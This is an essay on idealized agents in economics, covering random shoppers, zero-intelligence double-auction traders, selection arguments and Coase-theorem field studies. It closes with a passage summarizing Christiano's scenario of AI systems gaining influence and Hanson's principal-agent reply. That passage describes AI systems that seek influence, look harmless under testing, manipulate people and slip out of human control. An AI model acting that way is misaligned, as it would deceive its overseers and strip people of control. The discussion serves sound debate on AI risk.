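Becker's shoppers pick a point on this line at random, with every point equally likely, so they buy between 0 and 20 cups and the average is 10. If the price rises to €5, nobody can afford more than 12 cups, and the average falls to 6. One shopper may still buy more than before, such as 4 cups at the old price and 11 at the new one, but the average of a thousand shoppers will almost certainly be close to 6.

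Part of the fall occurs because the price rise makes shoppers poorer. To remove this effect, suppose each shopper has just enough money to buy the old average purchase, 10 cups and €30 of other things, at the new price. That takes €80, which buys at most 16 cups, so the average is 8 cups, still fewer than 10.

Becker's model correctly predicts whether people will buy more or less of something when its price changes, but it gets the amount right only by chance. Shoppers in the model spend half their money on coffee, on average, whatever it costs. When the price of salt doubles, real people buy nearly as much as before and spend more on it. Moscati and Tubaro (2011) conclude in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* that the model provides only a weak defense of rational choice theory.

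Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this, because a downward-sloping demand curve does not mean that goods go to the people who want them. For example, a shopper who hates coffee may still buy eleven cups. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so the model does not explain who raises the price to €5 or why.

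### Traders who bid at random

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports an experiment in which random traders set the prices themselves. They traded in a double auction, the system behind most large financial exchanges. Buyers can call out bids and sellers offers at any time. Each new bid must be higher than the best bid so far, and each new offer must be lower than the best offer. When a bid is at least as high as an offer, the two traders deal at whichever price came first, and the bidding starts again. Vernon Smith had reported in 1962 that people trading this way soon reach prices close to where supply equals demand, though none of them knows the others' costs or values.

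Gode and Sunder replaced the people with twelve computer programs, six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a private value for each unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost for each unit it could sell. When its turn came, a program offered a random price of up to 200. Some programs could offer any price in this range, while others could not offer a price that would lose them money, so a buyer with a value of 90 never bid more than 90, and a seller with a cost of 60 never offered to sell for less than 60. No program remembered or learned anything.

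Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The largest possible total gain is 15. Traders achieve it if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 1, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 3, and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 5, for gains of 9, 5 and 1. If the buyer at 10 instead trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, all five pairs trade without a loss, but each pair gains only 1 and efficiency is 33 percent.

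Business students traded under the same conditions. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) summarizes the results across five patterns of supply and demand.

| Traders | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students | About 99% | Soon settled near the predicted price |
| Random programs that could not trade at a loss | About 99% | Varied widely, but less toward the end of each period |
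| Random programs without this limit | Below 90% | Did not settle |

In *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder 2023), one of the experimenters recalls that they spent months looking for the bug they assumed had caused this result. They found many bugs, but none that changed it.

A simpler auction shows why random bidding can work. Suppose one concert ticket is for sale, worth 100 to Ann and 50 to each person in a very large crowd. A lottery would almost certainly give it to someone in the crowd. Now suppose everyone bids a random amount up to what the ticket is worth to them, and the highest bid wins. Someone in the crowd will bid almost 50, so Ann wins only if she bids more than that, which happens half the time. On average, the ticket is worth 75 to whoever gets it.

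| Value to each person in the crowd | Average value to the winner of a lottery | Average value to the winner of the auction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 90 | 90 | 91 |

The average is never lower than 75. The crowd's bids rarely beat Ann's if it cares little about the ticket, and if it wants the ticket almost as much as she does, little is lost when she is outbid. Sunder reports the same worst case of 75 percent for auctions in which only buyers bid. Letting sellers make offers too raises the worst case to 81 percent, if the auction collects all bids and offers before matching them.

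### What the traders contribute

The ticket auction works only because nobody bids more than the ticket is worth to them. If everyone bid at random up to 200, the highest bid could come from anyone, and the auction would assign the ticket by chance, as a lottery does.

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on loss-making trades as part of the market's rules, because traders have to be able to pay. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, answer that a market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but has no information about what the good is worth to her. Someone with 200 in cash who values a good at 90 can still bid 150. The ban is therefore an assumption about the traders, who must have enough judgment to refuse a bad deal. This seems right and makes the experiment less surprising, but refusing bad deals still takes far less judgment than the textbook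 agent has.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. Prices vary less toward the end of a trading period because fewer deals are possible. In Tubaro's example, once the two best pairs have traded, the only possible deal left is between the buyer at 6 and the seller at 5. But the programs don't learn from this, so prices vary widely again when the next period starts. The standard deviation of prices in a typical period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a wheat exchange where the first contract sells for $624, the next for $371 and a later one for $736. Even if the last contract of the day sold close to the equilibrium price, that would not show that the market had converged.

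Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that when supply and demand are asymmetric, even the average price among random traders misses the equilibrium price, by an amount economists can calculate in advance.

Suppose six buyers each want one unit, which they value at 150, and six sellers each have two units, which cost them 50 apiece. Since there are twice as many units as buyers want, sellers who wanted a profit would undercut each other until the price was 50. But sellers who choose prices at random ask for anything from 50 to 200, and buyers who do the same bid anything from 0 to 150. These ranges are mirror images around 100, so the first trade takes place at 100 on average. Later prices vary too, and since no seller accepts less than 50, the average price must be above 50.

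Yet given enough time, this market is perfectly efficient. All six buyers get their unit, and each trade produces a total gain of 100 at any price. The auction's rules and the traders' refusal to trade at a loss are enough to get the goods to the right people, but the price also depends on how sellers respond when they fail to sell.

Cliff and Bruten used programs that learned a little, and got prices much closer to those of human traders. A seller program raises its asking price after a deal is made above that price, and lowers it after missing a deal. Such learning also affects how the gains from trade are divided. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, describes an experiment at IBM in 2001 in which two kinds of learning program traded against people. The programs earned 2 to 3 percent more than they would have at the equilibrium price, and the people earned 12 percent less.

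### Survival of the profitable

Competition might make up for the limits of firms, as the auction does for those of random traders. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they have chosen at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. An economist who knows which road has gas can predict the traffic without knowing how anyone chose a road. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic does too, even though no traveler has changed course. Friedman later used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits.

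Alchian thought this made surveys like Lester's a poor test of the theory. Suppose half the firms in an industry make their output with 10 workers and 10 machines, and the other half make the same output with 8 workers and 13 machines. If a worker and a machine each cost 10, the first method costs 200 and the second 210. If the wage rises to 20, the first costs 300 and the second 290. Every manager may truthfully say in a survey that wages do not affect how many people the firm employs. But firms using the first method now have higher costs and are more likely to fail, so the industry ends up employing fewer people for each unit it makes.

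Evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization both cite Alchian's paper as support, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009). Alchian's paper gives the defenders of profit maximization less support than they need, because he insisted that a firm must make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. The textbook manager who triples the unit cost gives up some profit but stays in business, because the firm has no rivals.

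Also, competition can only select from what firms have tried. Alchian saw conventional markups as rules that firms had copied from successful firms, but these were not necessarily the best rules available. Trial and error finds the best choice only if a manager can tell whether each change helped and every step toward the best choice is an improvement. Alchian compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound. He warned economists against expecting firms to end up at the ideal choice.

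In 1964 Sidney Winter, who later built the evolutionary models with Nelson, examined what the selection argument requires:

- Some firms must already be making the most profitable choices.
- They must keep following the rules that led to those choices, or this year's success will not carry over to the next.
- They must use their profits to grow, so that they take business from the others.
- New firms must not keep bringing the bad rules back.
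- Conditions must stay the same long enough for all this to happen.

The last requirement is hard to meet. If the better firms start with half of the market and grow by 5 percent a year while the others grow by 3 percent, the better firms will need 114 years to reach a 90 percent share.

Selection also tests rules only under conditions that have occurred. As long as this manager happens to charge the same price as one who maximizes profit, competition cannot favor either, and both will still be in business when the cost changes. Economists therefore have the least reason to rely on selection when they predict the effects of something new.

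### Do investors with correct beliefs win?

Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that correct beliefs are not always enough for an investor to survive in financial markets. This is true even though these markets seem well suited to eliminating investors who make mistakes, since they lose money to those who don't.

Suppose investors can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that comes up heads 60 percent of the time.

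| Believed chance of heads | Share of wealth bet on heads each time | Long-run growth of wealth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | +2.0% |
| 60% | 50% | −3.3% |
| 55% | 10% | +1.5% |

The investor who is wrong about the coin but bets cautiously will almost certainly end up richer than the one who is right but bets half their money each time. An expected-utility maximizer who cares only about the average amount of money would do even worse. Betting everything gains 20 percent on average, so this investor bets everything on each toss and loses it all the first time the coin comes up tails.

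In 2006 Blume and Easley found conditions under which investors with correct beliefs eventually own almost everything that those with persistently wrong beliefs once had, whatever their attitude to risk. The conditions are that investors are equally patient and choose how much to save as well as what to bet on, the economy's total wealth stays within limits, and there is a contract to trade on every possible event. If some contracts are missing, as in every real market, the result can fail. For example, investors may save more because of a mistaken belief, and so outlast those with correct beliefs.

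### How long unproductive firms survive

Competition does not quickly remove badly run firms. If it did, the firms that remained in an industry would be about equally productive, but their productivity varies widely. The economist Chad Syverson reported in a 2011 survey of the research that, within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow had found ratios of more than five to one in China and India. Much of a plant's advantage or disadvantage lasts from one year to the next.

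Part of the gap may be measurement error. Economists often calculate productivity from revenue, so a plant that charges high prices can look efficient. But Syverson, with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger, also found large gaps in industries with nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, where they could measure physical output. Less productive plants were more likely to close, but demand for a plant's product affected its survival more than efficiency did.

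The concrete industry also provides good evidence that competition does some of what Alchian expected. Trucks cannot carry concrete far before it hardens, so plants compete only with others nearby. In 2004 Syverson reported that in areas with more construction, and therefore more plants for customers to choose from, productivity was higher on average and differed less between plants.

Selection can also weaken. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and two colleagues found in 2020 that American firms' growth had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s. Imitation may not make up for this, since few of the practices that consultants taught Indian textile firms spread to other firms in the study.

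### Which results carry over to new kinds of actor

Some results hold under few assumptions about the people involved. No shopper with €60 can buy 13 cups of coffee at €5 each, and this limit lowers average purchases whether the shoppers are wise, foolish or not human. Traders in a double auction achieve most of the possible gains from trade if they keep bidding and refuse to lose money, at least with patterns of supply and demand like those Gode and Sunder tried. An economist can apply these results to actors nobody has observed before, after checking that the actors meet these few requirements.

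Other results depend on how the actors behave. The price falls to 50 only if sellers who are left out undercut their rivals. After its costs rise, the textbook firm charges the most profitable price only if its manager looks for it. How traders divide the gains depends on their skill. To predict any of these results for a new kind of actor, an economist has to study that actor.

Selection helps little when actors have just entered a market, because competition has not yet had time to remove those that do badly. Actors must also differ from one another, or selection cannot favor some over others and their errors will not cancel out. If a thousand of Becker's shoppers were copies of one program and all made the same random choice, there would be a 30 percent chance that all of them bought more coffee after the price rise.

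## Bargaining without costs compared with real institutions

Researchers can check an idealized argument about a particular trade or institution by reading its records or talking to the people in it. If the conclusion fails even where the assumptions hold, the reasoning is flawed. Researchers may also find that the theorist reasoned correctly from a false assumption, or overlooked an arrangement that people use in place of a bargain.

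### Bees and orchards

The Coase theorem assumes that deals cost nothing. In 1952 the economist James Meade gave an example at the other extreme, where nobody can make a deal at all. In the passage that Econlib reprints, beekeepers' bees feed on the blossom of apple trees in the same region. A farmer who plants more trees helps the beekeepers make more honey, but Meade assumed that the farmer cannot charge them for it, so farmers plant too few trees. Bees also pollinate the trees, and beekeepers who cannot charge for that will keep too few hives. Meade proposed taxes and subsidies as a remedy.

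Steven Cheung, another economist, studied beekeepers and farmers in Washington State and reported in 1973 that they regularly paid each other, under written and spoken contracts. Beekeepers move their hives from crop to crop as each comes into flower. Apple growers pay to have the hives because apple blossom yields little honey, while beekeepers pay mint farmers because mint yields plenty.

Suppose it costs a beekeeper 12 to keep a hive in a field while the crop is in flower. If the bees make honey worth 2, the beekeeper will want at least 10 from the farmer. If they make honey worth 15, the beekeeper can pay the farmer up to 3 without losing money.

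A harder problem is that bees fly over fences, so a grower who hires no hives can benefit from the neighbors' bees. Cheung found that growers dealt with this by custom. They expected each grower to have about as many hives per acre as the orchards nearby, and thought badly of anyone who didn't.

Meade's logic was sound, but he got the facts about beekeeping wrong. The mistake mattered because governments acted on similar reasoning. According to *The Fable of the Bees Revisited*, supporters of the American government's honey program often justified it as a way to encourage pollination. In a passage reprinted in *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Cheung complained that economists had been "distilling their policy implications from fables". He accepted that contracts have costs and that these costs change how markets work.

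American farmers were paying beekeepers roughly $350 million a year by about 2012. But these contracts cover only bees that somebody owns. A farmer who leaves a hedge standing for wild bees still cannot charge the neighbors for the pollination, so Meade's argument applies there.

### Lighthouses

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that building lighthouses was a proper job for government, because nobody could make a passing ship pay. Paul Samuelson wrote in his textbook that lighthouse keepers cannot collect fees from ships, and that even if they could, it might be better not to charge. Letting one more ship use the light costs nothing, so a toll that keeps a ship away loses the benefit to that ship without saving any money.

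Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, complained that no economist who used lighthouses as an example had studied them thoroughly. In England, private individuals had built them for profit since the early 1600s. A builder got a patent from the Crown, usually after shipowners had signed a petition saying they wanted the light and would pay for it. Agents, often customs officials, then collected the toll in port, at a fixed rate per ton for each lighthouse the ship had passed. Private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820. Private individuals and organizations still ran 22 of the 46, and Trinity House, an old seamen's guild with public duties, ran the rest.

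Some lighthouse owners did very well. Trinity House had to pay £445,000 for the lighthouse on the Skerries after Parliament decided in 1836 to put all the lighthouses under its control. Others lost money, including Henry Winstanley, who spent £8,000 on lighthouses on the Eddystone rocks and collected £4,000. He died there in 1703 when a storm swept the tower away.

Coase concluded that private enterprise can provide lighthouses, with the government only establishing and enforcing property rights. But these property rights were unusual, because the Crown decided who could build, fixed the toll and made ships pay it whether or not they wanted the light. The English system therefore fits quite well with Mill's earlier statement that nobody would build a lighthouse for profit "unless indemnified and rewarded from a compulsory levy made by the state". Coase himself thought that Mill probably had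 such tolls in mind.

*The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing* uses Coase's own method, the historical case study, to challenge his claim that the English system was privately financed and fairly efficient. Block and Barnett (2009), in *Coase and Bertrand on lighthouses*, agree that Coase overlooked the taxpayers' share of the cost, but argue that private owners could have supplied lighthouses anyway. The best evidence for their view may be a private lightship moored at the Nore, in the Thames estuary, from 1731. *The lightship in economics* (2018) reports that it made a profit without any government help in collecting payments, and that Trinity House later crowded out private efforts to build others. The Nore lightship is a better counterexample to Mill than Coase's lighthouses, though a busy approach to London may have been an unusually easy place to find paying customers.

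Coase answered Samuelson's point about the extra ship with figures. Tolls for British lighthouses came to £8.9 million in 1971–72, about 0.6 percent of the very roughly £1,400 million a year it cost to run the ships trading with Britain. A ship also stopped paying after six foreign voyages or ten domestic ones in a year. Coase doubted that the tolls kept many ships away, if any. Samuelson's reasoning was valid, but the loss he was worried about was tiny. Coase also thought that shipowners watched the lighthouse budget closely because they paid for it, an advantage that would disappear if taxpayers paid instead.

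Coase's history corrected the belief that nobody could charge ships and described an institution the textbooks had left out. It provides little evidence about bargaining, since shipowners did not negotiate their tolls.

### Cattle in Shasta County

The law professor Robert Ellickson found a place to test Coase's imaginary example of a rancher's cattle straying onto a farmer's crops. In Shasta County, California, the county board can change the liability rule that Coase discussed. On "open range", cattle owners do not have to pay for damage their animals do by accident on unfenced land. When the board "closes" an area, owners there must pay even if they were careful. The board had closed areas dozens of times since 1945.

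If neighbors can bargain freely, closing the range should not change how many cattle people keep or how well they fence them. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, found that fence quality indeed did not depend on the law, but because most neighbors ignored the law, not because they bargained around it. The law was costly to learn and enforce, and many who thought they knew it were wrong.

The neighbors relied on norms instead, and hardly ever sued. They believed that owners should control their animals whether or not the law required it. They put up with minor damage and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom a favor. If someone repeatedly let cattle stray, the others gossiped, then made threats, and occasionally acted on them.

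The theorem correctly predicted that the law would have little effect, but Ellickson called its explanation "exactly backward". The law had little effect because transaction costs were high, not because they were low. In Coase's example, a rancher keeps a steer that ruins a farmer's crops if the law doesn't make him pay for the damage and a deal would cost too much. In Shasta County, the rancher would probably fetch the steer without anyone negotiating a price, because he will soon need the farmer's goodwill.

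Why the law is irrelevant affects what we should expect in other cases. If it is irrelevant because bargaining is costless, it should be just as irrelevant between strangers who can bargain easily. If it is irrelevant because of norms, it should matter more when a neighbor is about to move away, or when the damage is too large for any favor to make up for it.

The law had some effect even in Shasta County. *Your Book Review*, a review of Ellickson's later book, reports that traditional ranchers, who could not afford fences, gave up their grazing leases in an area after the board closed it. Ranchers with irrigated and fenced pasture also opposed the closures, but carried on as before.

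Caplan, an economist, argues that the Coase theorem should lead us to expect informal norms, since they let neighbors easily get the gains from cooperating. This is reasonable, but it makes the theorem much harder to test, because almost any successful cooperation would then support it. Caplan's argument also needs an explanation of why norms should be efficient. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* points out that Ellickson did not give one. Karsten's *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden* uses historical records of straying animals in Britain's former colonies to criticize both Coase and Ellickson for explaining behavior with a rational economic man.

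### Bargaining after a lawsuit

Shasta County's neighbors mostly stayed out of court. For *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, Ward Farnsworth, another law professor, interviewed the lawyers from twenty lawsuits over things like noise and smells. By Coase's reasoning about the confectioner and the doctor, a factory that loses such a case should offer to pay the neighbor for permission to continue if making the noise is worth more to the factory than quiet is to the neighbor.

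The two sides did not bargain after the judgment in any of the twenty cases. The lawyers said the parties would not have bargained if the other side had won, either. By then the two sides often hated each other, and many people did not think of quiet or clean air as something to sell.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Twenty cases is a small sample, and the lawyers were guessing about what would have happened after a different verdict. In some cases the court may have given the right to the side that valued it more, which would have left nothing to trade. The sample also leaves out neighbors who settled before trial, and they may be the ones who bargain well. But the evidence does suggest an obstacle that economists tend to miss when they say that two people can negotiate easily. After two years of litigation, neither neighbor may be willing to call the other.

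### Testing the theorem in a laboratory

Experimenters can remove most of these obstacles. In experiments that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer reported in 1982, students bargained face to face over small sums. In one version, a coin toss gave one student the right to choose the outcome alone. The winner could take $12 and leave the other student with nothing, but if the two agreed, they could divide $14.

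Nearly all the pairs got the $14, as the theorem predicts. But many winners then agreed to split it evenly, accepting $7 when they could have taken $12 without asking anyone, which people who care only about money would not do. In later experiments, Hoffman and Spitzer had students win the right in a simple game and told them they had earned it, and these winners kept more for themselves.

In a 1990 study, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to a random half of a class of 44 students and let the students trade. The theory predicts that about half of the 22 mugs would change hands, but only one to four did in each of four rounds. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer would pay less than $3. The cost of trading cannot explain this, because when the same students had earlier traded tokens redeemable for fixed amounts of cash, they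 made about as many trades as the theory predicts.

People seem to value some things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. If so, a court's decision about who gets a right can determine who ends up with it, even when bargaining is free. Suppose the doctor would pay at most 50 for quiet but would want at least 100 to give it up, and using the machinery is worth 75 to the confectioner. Whichever of them the court favors, the other won't offer enough to change the outcome.

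| Who holds the right | Most the other side will offer | Least the holder will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 75 | 100 | Quiet |
| Confectioner | 50 | 75 | Noise |

This is the closest any of these cases comes to a refutation, because it does not depend on the cost of making a deal. The theorem assumes that quiet is worth the same to the doctor whether or not he already has a right to it.

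It is less clear how often this matters. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared when they first gave people training and practice. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler themselves did not expect the effect for goods that people hold only to resell, such as mugs in a shop. The theorem may therefore predict bargaining between two companies better than bargaining between two homeowners.

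### General Motors and Fisher Body

Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly, but he did not say much about where the costs come from. In 1978 Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian proposed one source. Suppose a supplier buys dies (heavy molds that shape sheet metal) that fit only one carmaker's models. The carmaker can then demand a lower price, because the dies are nearly worthless to anyone else. Economists call this a holdup. A supplier that expects this will not buy the dies without some protection, and one solution is for the carmaker to own the supplier.

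Their main example was General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made closed car bodies, with a roof and windows. In the story as summarized in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland 2000), GM agreed in 1919 to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher's investment but left GM with no other supplier, so the contract fixed the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected. Fisher took advantage of the contract by using too much labor and refusing to build its plants next to GM's, and GM ended this in 1926 by buying the company.

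The formula did give Fisher a reason to behave this way. If shipping a body from a distant plant cost an extra $10, the price of the body rose by $11.76, and Fisher kept the $1.76. The 17.6 percent markup applied to labor and transport but not to the cost of buildings and machines, so Fisher also saved money by not building a new plant.

The story drew little attention at first. According to *The holdup game* (2020), Coase thought it became famous only after he and Klein disagreed about it following a conference in 1987. It then appeared in many textbooks. In 2000 the *Journal of Law and Economics* published three papers that used court records and company archives to challenge it, along with Klein's reply.

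#### What the archives showed

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, pointed out that GM had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40 percent in 1926. His research assistant found that nearly all of Fisher's new plants were close to GM's, in places such as Pontiac, St. Louis and Buffalo, and GM had paid for some of them. Coase found no evidence that Fisher deliberately used inefficient methods, which would also have hurt its sales to other carmakers. GM had put several of the Fisher brothers, who ran the company, on its board and executive committee, which it would hardly have done if they were cheating it.

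Coase also had a counterexample in A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames, which he had visited as a student in 1932. Much of its equipment was useful only for GM's cars, yet the two companies got along under ordinary contracts for decades. Coase thought that contracts and the hope of future business usually prevent holdups.

Freeland agreed that there had been no holdup before 1926, but explained the purchase differently. GM wanted the Fisher brothers themselves, because it knew little about making closed bodies. It also wanted to design bodies and chassis together, and to stop Fisher from supplying rivals such as Chrysler. In the third paper, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber likewise argued that GM wanted better coordination and the brothers' talents, and that the two companies had trusted each other.

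#### Klein's reply

In *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) accepted that Fisher had put most of its plants in the right places between 1919 and 1924, but argued that the contract broke down only afterward. GM's output rose by 42 percent in 1925 and 48 percent in 1926, and closed cars rose from 43 percent of the industry's sales in 1924 to 72 percent in 1926. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies in Flint, Michigan, beside the Buick factory. Fisher insisted on making them in Detroit, 57 miles away. GM's president, Alfred Sloan, later testified that the contract had become "burdensome" and that buying the rest of Fisher was "a must".

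Freeland does not deny the dispute over Flint, but he thinks Fisher had ordinary reasons to stay in Detroit, where it had its largest plant and important customers besides GM. He also argues that GM could have overruled Fisher, because an agreement that kept GM from voting its 60 percent of the shares had expired in October 1924. Klein answers that GM still chose only half of Fisher's directors, and cites Sloan's testimony that GM had to respect the other shareholders' rights under the contract.

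Freeland and Klein also disagree about what the brothers stood to gain. Freeland notes that after 1924 their bonuses depended on GM's success, not Fisher's. Klein replies that they still owned about 20 percent of Fisher but less than 2 percent of GM through the bonus plan. If Fisher overcharged GM by $100, the brothers would gain about $20 as owners of Fisher and lose less than $2 as owners of GM. Klein's argument is stronger, though a motive does not prove that the brothers acted on it.

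Even the purchase price is open to interpretation. GM gave $136 million of its own stock for Fisher shares with a market value of $92.3 million. Klein sees the premium as the payment Fisher had been holding out for. Freeland reports that Sloan rejected a plan to push the price down because he feared it would drive the Fisher brothers away.

#### Was it a holdup?

The usual version of the story is wrong about the plants, and there is almost no evidence for its claim about wasteful labor. There is still a serious dispute over whether a holdup occurred at one large plant, and the answer depends partly on the definition. Klein counts it as a holdup when a company exploits a gap in a contract and the investments its partner has already made, even if the company keeps to every written term. Fisher could have done this while having good business reasons to stay in Detroit. Evidence that the brothers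 would have built in Flint for a price would support Klein's view, while evidence that they would have refused any reasonable offer would support Freeland's.

Klein later made his claim harder to test. In 2000 he wrote that the contract worked well until 1924. But in *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (2009), he argues that a holdup need not waste much, so Fisher may have been holding up GM in 1922–24 even while building its plants where GM wanted them. If a holdup is consistent with both well-placed and badly placed plants, we can no longer use their location to determine whether there was one.

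Freeland found that in 1934, after the merger, the Fisher brothers threatened to leave GM together unless it gave them a chance to make back the fortunes they had lost in the Depression. Sloan agreed, and they got options on 100,000 GM shares at $40 each. GM owned the factories by then, but its managers still didn't know how to run the body business without the Fishers. Klein puts the value of the options at only about $1 million, compared with the $65 million the brothers had received in 1926. Even so, the episode shows a limit to the 1978 remedy, because buying a supplier's dies doesn't give a company ownership of what the supplier's managers know.

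Wright (2007), in *Klein v. Coase III*, thinks the argument over Fisher Body adds little to our understanding of firms. The theory of holdups has other support, including many of the tests that Tadelis and Williamson cite. But economists had used Fisher Body to show that a holdup could force a merger where a contract had failed, and the case is no longer enough to show this by itself. The blog post *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) suggests that economists accepted the story so readily simply because they like a good example.

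### Where the arguments went wrong

In most of these cases, economists reasoned correctly from false assumptions about a particular place. Meade and Samuelson thought people could not collect payments that they were in fact collecting. Anyone who expected nuisance victims to sell their rights made the opposite mistake. An economist therefore could not have corrected both errors by assuming that deals are generally harder, or generally easier, than in the models. In Shasta County, even a correct estimate of bargaining costs would have misled an economist who knew nothing about the neighbors' norms.

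None of the field studies shows that the Coase theorem is false, because bargaining was not free in any of them. Only the laboratory comes close to the theorem's conditions. There, the theorem predicted trading in tokens well but trading in mugs badly. This difference points to an assumption that economists can check, that owning a thing does not change how much people value it.

Economists who preferred realistic theories also made mistakes. Coase understated the Crown's role in financing lighthouses, in a paper where he criticized other economists for not studying them. Klein, Crawford and Alchian were trying to explain real contracts when they got the story of Fisher Body wrong. A 1934 book listed Fisher's plants, but the papers that checked the story against the plants' locations were not published until 2000.

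## Perfectly rational agents in the argument about AI risk

In 2019 the dispute over idealized agents became part of an argument about whether people could lose control of the future to AI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how AI systems might gradually take influence away from people. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this did not fit what economists know about principals and agents. Much of his evidence came from models in which the agent is perfectly rational.

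### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with goals that are easy to measure. A political campaign can learn to win someone's vote by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but nobody can use trial and error this way to help the voter decide whether the candidate would make society better. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, because AI systems can search through far more strategies than people can. Police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would correct such problems at first, but eventually the systems would become too complex to understand. Meanwhile people would be getting richer, so they would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

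The other half of the scenario is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers train a system by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to get it. Tests might not expose such a system, since it would have a reason to look harmless. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce one. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, but developers might also get its goals roughly right before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence.

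Systems of this kind would behave well as long as people could replace them. But a war or a natural disaster might make many automated systems fail at once. If people could not recover, the systems would no longer gain anything by cooperating. People could also lose control quietly. For example, a general might give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated this as a claim about delegation. Because a principal cannot see everything its agent knows and does, the principal may get less of what it wants, and the agent may earn an agency rent. This rent is anything above the least the agent would accept for the job. Hanson expected both losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI systems did twice as much for us, we would get about twice the benefit and they would earn about twice the rent. He read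 Christiano as saying that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would end up far worse off.

Hanson knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency that supported this. Economists had found that delegation is harder when agents can hide more, results are noisy, the people involved are impatient or afraid of risk, an agent is hard to replace, or agents can easily coordinate, but not that it is harder when agents are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson called "infinitely smart", and typically predict modest rents and losses.

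Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would be worse off with a more capable helper, or if all the available helpers became more capable, and he suspected the opposite. The relationship between people and AI might be special, but he thought that anyone who believed so had to argue for it. Even if the problem turned out to be severe, he saw little reason to work on it long before anyone knew the details, just as it would have been much too early to worry about cars in the year 1000.

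Hanson set aside an older worry that AI systems might earn more than people, save their income and eventually own most of the world's capital. That could happen even if every AI system did exactly the job it was paid to do.

### Why an agent earns a rent

Suppose a principal hires an agent for a project worth 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.4 if the agent does the minimum and 0.8 if it makes an effort, which costs the agent 2. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and cannot fine the agent. Neither of them minds risk, and the agent has no other offer.

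If the principal could see the effort, it would pay 2 for it and keep 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14. As it cannot, it has to pay for success instead. With a bonus of b, the agent makes the effort only if

0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.4b,

so the bonus must be at least 5. (Suppose the agent makes the effort when the two sides are equal.) The agent then expects to receive 4 for an effort that costs 2, which leaves it a rent of 2. The principal gets 16 − 4 = 12. Without a bonus it would get 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the bonus is worth paying.

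Competition between agents does not remove this rent. A rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 4, but the principal should refuse, because the rival would then gain more by doing the minimum (1.6) than by making the effort (1.2).

Fines remove this rent. If the principal pays the agent 3 for success and fines it 2 for failure, the agent expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 − 2 = 0 from making the effort and 0 from doing the minimum. The agent is then just willing to make the effort, and the principal gets the full 14. Few AI agents have money to pay a fine, but developers can penalize a system in training at almost no cost. If training penalties work like fines, this kind of rent may matter less for AI than for people.

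The model supports Hanson. If the value of the project and the cost of effort both double, the agent's rent doubles to 4 and the principal's gain doubles to 24. The principal also cannot lose by hiring the agent, because it knows everything the agent might do and would never offer a contract that left it worse off than no contract.

### An action the principal has not thought of

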